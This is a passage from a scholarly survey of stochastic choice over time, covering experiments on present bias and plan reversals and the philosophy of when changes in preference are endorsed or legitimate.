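ρ₁(·; A₁ | A₀, p) = ρ₁(·; A₁ | λA₀ + (1−λ){q}, λp + (1−λ)q)

Here λ is the probability that the person's choice counts. Otherwise she gets q whatever she picked. If she maximises expected utility, the chance of q shouldn't affect her choice, since it is the same for every option. Picking p therefore reveals the same thing about her as it would if the choice counted for certain, and on average she should behave the same way later in both cases.

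Frick and colleagues apply this to an example with two schools. The first offers a basic after-school programme, and parents can also pay for a private centre or keep the child at home. Parents at the second school have only the last two options. The private centre is chosen by 30 per cent of parents at the first school and 20 per cent at the second. The two schools attract different parents, which can explain the gap. If the parents were the same, the gap would look irrational, because an extra option shouldn't make an existing one more popular. To find out what parents at the first school would do without the basic programme, an analyst can look at those who applied there, lost an admissions lottery and ended up at the second school.

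This works only if attending the second school doesn't itself change what parents want. Frick and colleagues state that assumption as a separate axiom in the slides:

ρ₁(·| A₀, p, z) = ρ₁(·| A₀, p, z′)

Under the axiom most relevant to Heckman's problem, two people who chose the same lottery p should behave alike afterwards, even if one received z and the other z′. People who chose the same lottery have the same mix of preferences, and chance decides what each of them gets, as in the experiment with the randomly served dinners. If those who received z later choose differently from those who received z′, what they received caused the difference, perhaps through habit or learning, but the comparison doesn't show which.

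### Changing tastes or news about fixed ones

The general model allows utilities to move for any reason. In a special case, the person has fixed tastes that she doesn't fully know, and her utility at each date is her best estimate of them:

uₜ = E(ũ | what she knows at time t)

where ũ is her true utility. The estimates form a martingale, as in the earlier discussion of learning. When today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's menu, Frick and colleagues show that learning adds just one requirement to the version of their model with forward-looking people, under a mild technical condition. They call it consumption inertia. If some people choose x from a menu that includes y, then at least some of them must choose x again when they later face x and y alone.

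If diners are only learning what they like, the martingale property implies that a diner who now thinks meat is better than fish must have some chance of still thinking so next week. This limit doesn't apply when tastes change, so everyone who eats meat this week might be tired of it by next week and choose fish.

The later menu must have only two options, because with more, a learner may abandon a compromise. Suppose meat is worth 6 to the diner, and she thinks it equally likely that fish is worth 10 and mushrooms 0, or that fish is worth 0 and mushrooms 10. Fish and mushrooms each have an expected value of 5, so she orders meat. Once she knows her tastes, she will never order meat from the full menu again, but if the menu has only meat and fish, there is a 50% chance that she will still choose meat.

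This requirement is a very weak test. If a thousand people choose meat and one of them later chooses it over fish, the data satisfy it. Only a complete reversal by everyone would count against learning. Frick and colleagues also define a stronger pattern, consumption persistence, in which people who chose x last time are at least as likely to choose x now as people who chose something else, as long as today's menu contains nothing new. This corresponds to tastes that tend to stay near where they were. When utilities move among a finite set of possibilities according to fixed odds, and the set meets a technical condition, persistence holds only if people keep their old utility with some probability α and otherwise draw a new one at random. This was the case in the third town, where α was 0.64. Learning and consumption persistence can each occur without the other.

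Choices about menus can reveal more. A person who knows that her tastes may change, or that she may learn something, should never prefer a shorter menu to a longer one that contains it, and she should put off a decision when waiting is free. But someone who expects to make mistakes has a reason to want the shorter menu, because it leaves out dishes she might order by mistake. Frick and colleagues cite a model by Ke with this property.

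Many statistical models of choice over time don't clearly separate changing tastes from random noise. They add a random shock to the value of every action, including waiting. In the standard version, where the shocks are independent, the model predicts that people will sometimes choose a smaller menu over a larger one, and will decide early more than half the time even though they lose nothing by waiting. An analyst who uses such a model for people whose tastes do change will also misjudge their patience. In a simple problem of buying now or waiting, the model overstates both the patience of patient people and the impatience of impatient people.

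### Testing the model on two thousand people

Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, turned dynamic random utility into a statistical test for panels. Their version doesn't require expected utility. With three options there are six possible rankings, so over three periods a person can have any of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences of rankings. If ν is the list of shares of the population with each sequence, the model holds when

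ρ = Aν

for some shares ν that are never negative. Each column of the matrix A shows what people with one sequence would choose from every series of menus.

The test needs people who face different series of menus. If everyone sees the same menus in the same order, some sequence of rankings will explain anything they do. With varied menus, the model can be tested because the shares in ν can't depend on which menus people get. The model also restricts how choices in different periods can be related, so data can pass a test in each period and still fail the dynamic one. Pooling the periods can make a population look irrational when its members' preferences have only changed.

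The data came from 2,135 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One lottery gave an even chance of 0 or 50 tokens, another gave an even chance of 10 or 30, and the third was an even mixture of those two. Everyone saw each of the three pairs once, in one of six possible orders chosen at random. For 92 per cent of people, a fixed ranking could explain all three choices, but so it could for 75 per cent of people tossing coins, because only two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. Kashaev and colleagues treat the remaining 8 per cent as enough to reject the hypothesis that everyone has a fixed ranking. They could not reject dynamic random utility (p = 0.72), and their simulations suggest that the test would usually have detected a failure.

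This result also bears on whether choosing changes preferences. Some people chose between lotteries 1 and 2, then between 1 and 3. Others chose between 2 and 3, then between 1 and 3. If choosing a lottery made people like it more, the first group would pick 1 more often in the second question, because some of them had just chosen 1 and some of the other group had just chosen 3. Under dynamic random utility, both groups should pick 1 equally often, and Kashaev and colleagues found no significant departure from the model. That agrees with Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result for lotteries, but the evidence is indirect, since the test was of the model as a whole and might miss a small effect.

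Passing the test also does not show that people's tastes changed. Kashaev and colleagues suggest that some people may have misjudged the lotteries, and that fatigue or learning may have linked one mistake to the next. In the model, these mistakes appear as changes in utility.

The model failed when they added the requirement of expected utility (p < 0.001). Under expected utility, the mixed lottery is worth exactly the average of the other two, so nobody with a strict preference between those two can rank it first or last, but apparently too many people did. Someone who likes variety for its own sake might rank the mixed lottery first, although the test doesn't show why people departed from the rule. The failure matters for Frick and colleagues' second axiom because its justification depends on expected utility, which the first axiom doesn't need.

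Models in which consumption changes preferences have had mixed success. Kashaev and colleagues report that Demuynck and Verriest tested a version of Becker's habit model on a panel of Spanish households, and that only slightly more than half of the households passed. It is still an open question how the predictions of dynamic random utility relate to those of a habit model that allows for random variation.

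### When other people's preferences feed back

In their 2019 model, Frick and colleagues leave out any effect of choices on preferences, although they describe an extension in which past consumption affects utility. Pramanik's *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (August 2026) studies a different route, in which people infer from a public record of choices what others probably prefer, and this information changes their own later preferences. In Pramanik's example, investors choose repeatedly between a safe asset and a risky one. They watch the trading, form a view of how willing investors in the market are to take risks, and become more or less willing themselves.

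The model has a hidden preference state X, a public record Y, and a distribution μ, which describes what someone who had seen the record so far would infer about X. They move together in continuous time:

dX = b ds + σ dW + σ₀ dB

dY = h ds + Σ dB

The letters b and h stand for the average direction of movement, and σ, σ₀ and Σ for the size of the random movements from two independent sources of noise, W and B. All five, and the utility of each option, can depend on μ. If none of these depends on μ, the model reduces to dynamic random utility, in which μ is only an observer's opinion and does not affect anyone.

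Pramanik proves that when this feedback shows up in behaviour, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce the choices. The proof assumes that the movements respond smoothly to X, Y and μ, that the noise in the public record never vanishes, and that exact ties between options have probability zero. Further technical conditions guarantee that the equations have a solution. The most demanding assumption is that whenever a change in μ alters some people's rankings, the shares of choices also change on at least one menu, so the switches can't cancel out everywhere. Any two different distributions of preferences must also lead to different choices from some menu.

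The definition of feedback "showing up in behaviour" is also strict. Let C(z; A | ν, μ) be the share of people who choose z from A when the actual mix of preferences is ν and the inferred mix is μ. Feedback on current choices means that C changes when μ changes and ν stays fixed. But inference in the model is ordinarily correct, so ν equals μ and an observer sees only C(z; A | μ, μ).

Two imaginary markets show why this matters. In the first, all investors follow their own tastes, and a share v of them are bold and buy the risky asset. In the second, only half follow their own tastes, and the same share v of that half are bold. Each investor in the other half infers the share of bold investors, m, and buys the risky asset if m is above a personal threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share buying the risky asset is therefore v in the first market and 0.5v + 0.5m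 in the second. On ordinary days m equals v, so the two shares are the same. To tell the markets apart, someone would have to change m without changing v. If v stayed at 50 per cent and m rose from 50 to 70, the share buying would stay at 50 per cent in the first market and rise to 60 in the second.

An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to see the real choices of a bold group or a cautious one. To detect a slower effect on preferences themselves, it would need to show two initially similar groups different records for a while, then give both the same menu and the same information about others. Any remaining difference would then come from how their tastes had changed in between. Pramanik shows that, even with ideal data of this kind, choices identify how people rank the options and how the distribution of preferences moves, but not the particular equations behind them.

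The theory also explains little about Brehm's participants. In a large market, one investor's purchase hardly changes the public record, so the record's effect on her preferences comes mostly from other people's choices and almost not at all from her own.

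## Plans that are later reversed

People often plan to do the sensible thing next week but do something else when the time comes. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. Each person chose either fruit or something unhealthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again and denied knowing what anyone had picked the first time. Of the 99 people who had asked for fruit, about 70 now took an unhealthy snack. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

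Random error is a poor explanation for why switches between snacks are more common in one direction than the other, because the true-and-error model predicts equal numbers each way. Many economists have explained the imbalance as a conflict between what a person wants in advance and what the same person wants when the snack is in front of them.

### Present bias

In the standard version of this explanation, a person values a stream of future experiences as

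U = u(0) + β(δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …)

where u(t) is the utility she will get t periods from now. The factor δ is ordinary patience, and it shrinks utility a little more with each period of delay. The factor β applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. Someone with a β below 1 is present-biased. Economists call the formula quasi-hyperbolic because it resembles a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

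In Read and van Leeuwen's example, the healthy snack (say, fruit) gives a utility of 25 when eaten and 200 in the next period, while the unhealthy one (say, chocolate) gives 100 in each. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. For someone about to eat, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. If both snacks are a week away, β multiplies all the utilities. Fruit is then worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate 0.5 × 200 = 100, so she plans to have fruit. If β were 1, she would rank the snacks the same way on both dates, because the extra week would multiply both totals by the same power of δ.

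Between the plan and the meal, she learns nothing and her β, δ and utilities don't change. She disagrees with her earlier self only because the snack is closer. Economists therefore often model such a person as a series of selves playing a game against one another. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, each future self's preferences conflict with the current self's long-run preferences. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, points out that such a person has a motive to restrict her own later choices, for instance by holding assets she can't sell at once. But giving priority to the present doesn't always lead to reversed plans. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, use the term "present-focused preferences" for a wider class of models, and note that these preferences need not involve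 inconsistency over time or a wish for commitment.

### Three properties that any two determine

Suppose a researcher asks a student how much money would be as good to her as $100 paid a week earlier. The researcher can vary both the date of the question and the dates of the payments.

| Her answer | Date of the question | Dates of the two payments |
|---|---|---|
| x | Week 0 | Weeks 0 and 1 |
| y | Week 0 | Weeks 4 and 5 |
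| z | Week 4 | Weeks 4 and 5 |

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) uses these comparisons to define three properties. Her preferences are stationary if, on any one date, delaying both payments equally doesn't change how she ranks them, so x = y. They are time invariant if she ranks "now or in a week" the same way whatever the calendar date, so x = z. They are time consistent if she ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever she is asked, so y = z.

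Any two of these equations imply the third. For example, if x = y and x = z, then y = z. Halevy's proof for arbitrary dates and amounts follows the same steps. If moving the payments makes no difference, and moving the payments and the question together makes no difference, then moving the question alone makes no difference either.

Many experiments have compared only x and y. In Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 people went from preferring a larger, later reward to preferring a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both got shorter. This shows that their preferences weren't stationary, but we can conclude that they would abandon their plans only if we also assume that their preferences were time invariant. Read and van Leeuwen compared y and z, which shows that people abandoned their plans but not why. In both of the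 following cases y and z differ, but x = z for a present-biased person whose preferences haven't changed, and x = y for someone whose patience has changed over the month.

### Halevy's students

Halevy measured all three answers for first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who could easily collect a later payment because they met every week for tutorials. Each student went down a list of choices between $100 and a sum one week later, ranging from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. The student's answer was the point at which they switched to the later sum. Similar lists offered $10 against sums from $9.90 to $11. In the main experiment, students answered in week 0 and again in week 4, and a coin toss decided which of their two answers about weeks 4 and 5 would count. In a second experiment, the gap was five weeks, only the later answers counted, and the students didn't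 know in advance that they would face the same lists again. The analysis covers 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second. For the $100 lists, the students divided as follows.

| Pattern of answers | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| x = y = z | 41 | 22 |
| x = z, y different | 12 | 6 |
| x = y, z different | 25 | 12 |
| y = z, x different | 15 | 3 |
| All different | 24 | 16 |

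In the main experiment, 61 students were time inconsistent, and 25 of them (41 per cent) had stationary preferences. If answers one step apart on the list count as equal, 24 of 47 time-inconsistent students did (51 per cent). Halevy summarises the share as about half, which is a fair middle value, but it ranges from 35 to 64 per cent depending on the experiment, the size of the payment and how strictly one compares the answers.

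Present bias doesn't explain why the stationary students abandoned their plans. In week 0 they gave the same answer about "today or in a week" as about "in four weeks or five", so they gave no extra weight to being paid immediately. A month later they answered the first question differently, so their willingness to wait a week had changed. If preferences don't otherwise change, present bias predicts that x and z are equal and both above y. Only three of the 117 students in the main experiment and five of the 59 in the second showed this pattern.

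Some of this may be noise. Students gave x and y in the same sitting, so a passing mood or a rough rule of thumb could have made those two answers agree with each other but not with z. Halevy asked each question only once per session, so nobody can estimate the error rate as Birnbaum did. But random errors shouldn't move the average answer to an identical question. That average rose from $103.68 to $104.92 over the four weeks of the main experiment, and by a similar amount in the second experiment, which means the students as a group had become less willing to wait.

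Halevy suggests that some of them were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took an immediate $100 in week 0 or week 4 even when the alternative was $110 a week later, and only four of them had the same x and z. Part of this is expected, because people selected for an extreme answer on one of two dates will tend to give a less extreme answer on the other. But other evidence supports the cash explanation. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), a study of preferences after an Italian earthquake, finds that the patience people report rises and falls with their current income, and treats this as a bias in the reports. A shortage of cash doesn't explain all of Halevy's data, though. Excluding the 25 most impatient students leaves 41 who were time inconsistent, and 15 of those had stationary preferences.

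Halevy attributes the choices of students with y = z and a different x to the risk that comes with any delay. In week 0, a student may not trust the experimenter and so prefer money on the spot. But she may also expect that if the experimenter does turn up in week 4, waiting another week will be safe. She would then look present-biased in week 0 and still stick to her plan.

Some researchers object to using money at all, because people can borrow and save, so they needn't enjoy a payment on the date they receive it. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats studies of money separately from studies of consumption or effort. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found that people were time inconsistent about unpleasant work but not about money. Halevy thinks the experiment's design may explain the difference, partly because participants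 made their plans about work in a laboratory and revised them online.

### A consistent planner who changes her mind

A student who unexpectedly runs out of money and now wants her $100 at once is time inconsistent by Halevy's definition, even if she knew this could happen and made the best plan she could under uncertainty. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask what data would show that someone is not planning this way. The planner in their model has a single utility function that depends on her circumstances, such as how hungry she is. She ranks options in advance by their expected utility, using the correct probabilities. Later she learns her circumstances and picks the best option for them.

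Suppose that on the day there is an 80 per cent chance that she will feel normal, in which case the unhealthy snack is better by 1. There is a 20 per cent chance that she will have overeaten and crave something light, in which case the unhealthy snack is worse by 5. In advance, the unhealthy snack's expected advantage is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

so she orders fruit. On the day, there is an 80 per cent chance that she switches to chocolate. She has no self-control problem, and would make the same plan again.

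To match the Amsterdam results more closely, Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 62 per cent of people know a week ahead how they will feel and 38 per cent don't. Everyone in the second group and a fifth of the first order fruit, or 50 per cent in all. On the day, only 20 per cent want fruit, because about 30 per cent have switched to chocolate and nobody has switched to fruit.

The example works because a choice shows which snack someone prefers but not by how much. As with the diners who tried free samples, the share of people choosing an option can change predictably while the option's average value stays the same. A rare but strong reason to have fruit can outweigh a common but weak reason to have chocolate.

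Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem applies when the options lie along a line, such as the number of hours to work today, and each later ranking is strict and single-peaked, meaning that it has one favourite and ranks options lower the further they are from it on either side. If researchers know a person's full advance ranking, the data rule out that she is a consistent planner only when she ranked some option A above another option B in advance and is certain to rank B above A later. If they know only part of the advance ranking, a longer cycle of such comparisons can also rule this out.

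An example with two options shows why. Suppose she wants chocolate on 99 per cent of days. If chocolate is better by 1 unit of utility on those days, and fruit is better by 100 on the remaining 1 per cent, fruit still has the higher expected utility, by 0.01. However rare the exceptions are, a large enough utility difference on those days would justify the plan. The harder part of the proof shows that adding more options doesn't help to rule out a consistent planner, provided that the rankings are single-peaked. Without that condition, some other patterns can rule one out, but these are also demanding. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans whose data contain the required kind of reversal.

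Read and van Leeuwen argued against one version of this explanation, that people simply forget what hunger feels like. Some of their participants were hungry at both choices and others had just had lunch both times, so they could predict their appetite next week from how they felt when planning. Among those who had planned to eat fruit, 82 per cent of the hungry group and 62 per cent of the group that had eaten switched anyway, which makes forgetting an unlikely cause. The result doesn't rule out Strack and Taubinsky's planner, who knows the odds of each kind of day and is uncertain only about which kind it will be.

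The participants did make some forecasting mistakes. They chose a snack to eat after lunch the following week, when they would all be full, yet 44 per cent of hungry people picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just eaten. Someone who chooses next week's snack based on today's hunger isn't planning correctly, and Strack and Taubinsky don't count her as consistent. But their theorem implies that reversed choices alone can't reveal this kind of mistake either.

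### Present-bias estimates from 0.15 to 8.17

Researchers often want a number for β as well as a verdict on whether someone is consistent. Strack and Taubinsky describe a worker who has to divide a task between today and a later date. In advance she plans to do half of it on each. When the first day comes, she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If x is the share she does today, she chooses it to minimise the expected value of

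θ₁x^γ + βθ₂(1 − x)^γ

where θ₁ and θ₂ are how unpleasant the work is on each date and γ, which is above 1, sets how quickly it gets worse as she does more. The formulas in Strack and Taubinsky's appendix all have the form

log β = (γ − 1)m + k(γ − 1)²v/2

Here m and v are the average and variance of log(x/(1 − x)), about −0.2 and 0.25 for this worker. The number k depends on what she learns between making the plan and starting work.

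| What she learns | k | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant both days are, when the two are unrelated and equally uncertain | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how unpleasant the later day will be | +1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how unpleasant today is | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How unpleasant today is, when the later day tends to swing further the same way | +5 | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How unpleasant today is, when the later day tends to swing half as far the same way | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

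The same behaviour fits every row exactly. In the third row, the work is a little easier than average on most days and much worse on a few, so a worker without present bias would usually do more than half of it today. This worker does less than half, so her present bias must be strong. In the second row, the same reasoning applies to the later day and raises the estimate of β. A β above 1 means that she favours the future. Published estimates have generally used a regression that matches the first row, and that row gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

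With γ at 3, the two most extreme figures require a moderately bad day, one standard deviation worse than usual on the logarithmic scale, to make the work about seven times as unpleasant. Few office tasks vary that much. But even without the last two rows, the estimates range from 0.41 (severe present bias) to 1.11 (a slight bias towards the future).

### Putting a price on the options

To recover β, researchers need to know how much more someone wants one option than another, measured in something whose value doesn't change between the two decisions. Suppose the experimenters in Amsterdam had asked people how much they would pay for their preferred snack, with the money due some time after both choices. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a woman would pay $1 in advance to have fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, there is an 80 per cent chance that she would pay $1 for chocolate and a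 20 per cent chance that she would pay $5 for fruit. The average value of having fruit is then

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20

A consistent planner's advance price would equal this average, just as a Bayesian learner's estimate today equals the average of her possible estimates tomorrow. This woman's price was $1, so she isn't consistent. The fall in value is in the direction present bias predicts.

The same method estimates β. Suppose a worker asks for $9 in advance for an extra batch of work, and on the day she asks for $10 on average. The pay comes later in both cases, so she discounts it by β both times, but she discounts the work by β only when planning ahead. Her β is therefore 9/10, or 0.9, however much her price varies from day to day.

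This requires three conditions. The value of the money must not depend on which option she gets, an extra dollar must be worth the same to her however hungry or busy she turns out to be, and researchers must know how her utility rises with money. They can measure that relationship with lotteries or, for small sums, assume it is linear. Instead of money, they could use work that she has to do in a year's time, because she is unlikely to learn anything this week about how unpleasant it will be.

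Strack and Taubinsky think an experiment by Augenblick and Matthew Rabin nearly meets these conditions. People said how much unpleasant work they would do for various small amounts of money, paid later. Halevy's $100 payments are a worse measure because they were large for a student and some were paid immediately, when an unexpected shortage of cash could make a dollar worth more than usual.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment doesn't meet the conditions, because its participants divided work between two dates only a week apart and could learn more about either. Strack and Taubinsky reanalysed its data on 80 people, assuming that everyone had the same β and that surprises multiplied the cost of work. Even after they dropped the highest and lowest tenths of the individual estimates, the true β could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12.

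The participants went through the procedure twice, three weeks apart, which gives a rough idea of how much of the change in their plans came from a lasting trait. Their estimates of β from the two rounds had a correlation of −0.08, and the data rule out a correlation much above 0.15. Strack and Taubinsky square that limit and conclude that stable differences in present bias explain at most about 2 per cent of the variation. This seems too low, because a stable trait's share is the correlation itself, as with reliability in panel studies, so the limit is about 15 per cent. By the same reasoning, a food experiment with correlations of 0.2 to 0.33 implies a share of 20 to 33 per cent, not the 4 to 11 per cent they give. Most of the variation still comes from something else, which could be surprises, as Strack and Taubinsky think, or carelessness. They reply that planned and revised allocations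 had a correlation of about 0.8. But β is estimated from the gap between the two allocations, and small errors in each can make up much of a small gap.

Asking people whether they want to commit to their plans helps only a little. In this experiment, those who wanted to commit had lower estimates of β, averaging 0.86 in the first round compared with 0.96 for the rest. But a present-biased person who expects surprises may turn down commitment to stay flexible, and a consistent person may accept it by mistake. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, found that people in an experiment held over several dates often reversed their choices and often wanted flexibility. Neither ordinary nor hyperbolic discounting could account for their behaviour.

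Experimenters often let chance decide whether the plan or the revision takes effect, so that people have a reason to answer honestly both times. This may lead experimenters to underestimate present bias. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found more present bias when the workers' decision was certain to take effect.

In most studies, reversals lean towards immediate gratification, and despite their theorem, Strack and Taubinsky doubt that this is a coincidence. Present bias predicts that direction for snacks, work and entertainment. An explanation based on surprises can also fit each case, but only by assuming a rare and powerful reason for the virtuous choice every time. Present bias is therefore the more plausible explanation for much of the overall pattern, even though a consistent planner could also have made the choices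 in any one of these studies.

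## When a change of preference is endorsed or legitimate

Suppose someone orders fruit for next week, then takes chocolate when the week comes. She has ranked the same two snacks in opposite ways. Even if a friend buying her snack knew why she switched, the friend would still have to decide which ranking to follow. To decide, the friend needs to know whether she endorses the change on reflection and whether it came about legitimately.

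Philosophers have proposed several tests, and two cases show how they differ. Anna's school makes her take a course in classical music. She is bored for months, then starts to hear how the pieces fit together, and a year later she spends most of her free evenings at concerts. Ben has just moved to a city where he knows nobody. A friendly group invites him to dinner every night, keeps him short of sleep, tells him that his old friends are holding him back, and hides its real beliefs until he depends on it. A year later he wants nothing more than to serve its leader. Both are happy with what they have become, but most people would gladly help Anna act on her new preference and few would help Ben act on his.

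| Test | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self approves | Fails | Fails |
| The later self approves | Passes | Passes |
| Higher-order desires approve | Passes | Passes |
| The process was sound | Passes, on most versions | Fails |

Only the last test separates the two cases, and it is also the hardest to spell out.

### Approval before and after

Suppose that before the course an evening of football is worth 3 to Anna and a concert 1. Afterwards football is still worth 3, but a concert is worth 5, so she goes to the concert. By her old utilities the change costs her 2 every free evening, and by her new ones it gains her 2. This happens with any change of taste. Let u₀ and u₁ be a person's utility functions before and after, and let a₀ and a₁ be their favourite options from the same menu at those times. Then

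u₀(a₁) ≤ u₀(a₀)

u₁(a₁) ≥ u₁(a₀)

because a₀ is by definition the best option under u₀, and a₁ the best under u₁. An earlier self who cares only about what she will do can never gain from a change of taste, and a later self who judges in the same way can never regret one. Neither line depends on what caused the change, so both hold for Ben as well.

Real people also care about what sort of person they are, so they can welcome a change in advance or deplore it later. But Anna could not have welcomed her love of string quartets before the course, because she had no idea what there was to love. If every change needed the earlier self's approval, people would keep all their childhood tastes except those they could already see a reason to lose. We could instead require the earlier self to approve only the method of change. Anna might have agreed to a good musical education, but Ben might equally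 have agreed to make close friends and find a purpose, which is what the group offered him. If the approval is broad enough to allow growth that nobody can foresee, it will also allow a good deal of manipulation.

Later approval has the opposite fault, because the recruiters can manufacture it. They only have to continue until Ben is grateful, and the more thorough they are, the more strongly he will approve. One fix is to ask him again after he has spent six months away from the group and read what former members say about it. If he is no longer devoted by then, that is some evidence against the change. But Anna might also lose interest after six months spent without music and with friends who find it pretentious, and Ben's family could press him as hard as the group did. Someone has to decide which conditions give a fair answer, and they can't use Ben's approval to do it.

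### Desires about desires

Anna wants to go to the concert, and she is glad that she wants to. Wanting to go is a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. Second-order desires are desires about one's own desires, and in 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made them central to his account of what a person is. He compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to act on a different desire, so he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is glad of the craving. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

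Second-order desires are most informative when they predate the change. The diner who had long wanted to eat less meat approved of losing her craving before she lost it, so the loss can't have produced her approval. Anna had no such desire before her course. Ben now wants to be someone who longs to serve, but he acquired that desire at the same time as the longing.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that how people come to identify with a desire doesn't affect their responsibility. That may be right about responsibility, which was his subject, and we might well blame Ben for what he does to others on the group's behalf. But it doesn't follow that Ben's brother should help him sign over his flat. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and that it is unclear why they should have special authority. If third-order desires must back them, the same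 question arises about those.

John Christman (1991) instead judges a preference by its history. Roughly, a preference is someone's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, provided nothing impaired their reflection. If Anna watched a recording of her lessons, she would see a patient teacher and a lot of repetition, and would probably have no complaint. If Ben had read the recruiters' manual in his first week, he would have left, but after a year he might read it and say that he had been stubborn and needed such treatment. Christman's test therefore depends mainly on the proviso about impaired reflection to distinguish Ben's case from Anna's. The proviso seems easy to apply to lost sleep and lies, but harder to apply to praise and repetition, which Anna's teacher also used.

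### Wanting only what one can get

A preference can also look suspect when nobody has manipulated anyone. In the fable that gave Jon Elster the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it adjusts to fit the available options through a process the person isn't aware of. He was arguing against the view that a society does well as long as it satisfies people's wants. If poor people stop wanting what they can't have, their wants become easier to satisfy, and on that view their poverty starts to look harmless.

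Elster contrasted this with deliberate character planning, in which people train themselves to want what is possible, as the Stoics advised. He also contrasted it with learning, using a difference that an observer could check. If someone stops liking city life because she is stuck in the country, and likes it again as soon as she can move, she had only adapted. Someone who has tried both and prefers the country should keep that preference when her options change. Ben's case includes some adaptation, because he stopped missing his old friends once the group had cut him off from them.

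Critics reply that adapting is often sensible. Donald Bruckner argues that people who give up a hopeless ambition can have good reason to pursue what they now want instead, as long as the new preference survives reflection. Elizabeth Barnes objects to outsiders who dismiss disabled people's reports of contentment as adaptive, arguing that they do so only because they already assume the life is bad. Serene Khader warns that a woman who accepts an unequal arrangement may be making a shrewd bargain, with her desires undamaged. Khader would keep the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person would probably drop under better conditions. But applying her definition requires a view of what is good for people, whereas Elster looked only at how the preference arose.

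I doubt that adaptation alone tells us much about legitimacy. 

It matters more whether someone narrowed the options in order to change the person, as Ben's group did.

### Growing into a value

Anna's case would be different if she had chosen the course herself. Working to acquire a new value is puzzling, because a person's old ranking of evenings gives them no reason to do it. Agnes Callard calls this work aspiration, and one of her examples is a student in a music-appreciation class who bribes herself with chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. The student acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". She knows she doesn't yet hear what is good about the music, and she treats the chocolate as a stand-in for a better reason she hopes to have later.

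On this account the earlier self can take part in a change without foreseeing where it leads. But Ben may have been aspiring too, sensing that the group had something valuable he couldn't yet appreciate, and the recruiters may have planted that feeling. Aspiration explains how a change can be a person's own work, but others may still have interfered with that work.

Nora Ammann, who studies how AI systems might cause or block changes in people's values, builds on Callard's idea. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government makes decisions, not whether those decisions are good. In her account, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determined it and remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who all come to love jazz, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they changed. Daniel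 suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that an algorithm recommends and becomes obsessed. Ammann regards Daniel's change as largely legitimate, Elsa's as largely illegitimate, and Finley's as in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

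One objection is that people absorb the values of nearly every group they join, often without noticing, and that this is usually fine. Another is that consent may not be enough to make a change legitimate. A personality change caused by a head injury seems illegitimate and one caused by an antidepressant doesn't, perhaps because the patient agreed to take the drug. But a patient can agree without knowing about a rare side effect. People can also consent to every step of a change and still end up with terrible preferences. For example, a peaceful man might accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more murderous, and each pill would make him more willing to take the next.

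Another objection to Ammann's test is that some good changes can't safely be stopped halfway. Ammann grants that the test would forbid some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. She accepts this because the alternative is to ask what an idealised, better-informed version of the person would approve. There may be several such versions, and nobody knows how to find out what they would approve.

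Ammann calls the account provisional and names parenting and education as cases it still has to address. Anna's course was compulsory, so she could not have stopped it, and on a strict reading of the test her change does worse than Daniel's. The test is also hard to apply to Ben, who after a year may be free to leave but no longer wants to. For him, we have to ask what would have happened if he had acted on his doubts in the early months, when he still had them.

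### Showing people their own contradictions

Experimenters can observe at least some of what people endorse on reflection. The decision theorist Leonard Savage once made two choices between gambles that together broke one of his own axioms, or general rules of choice. He changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people also see their violations as errors.

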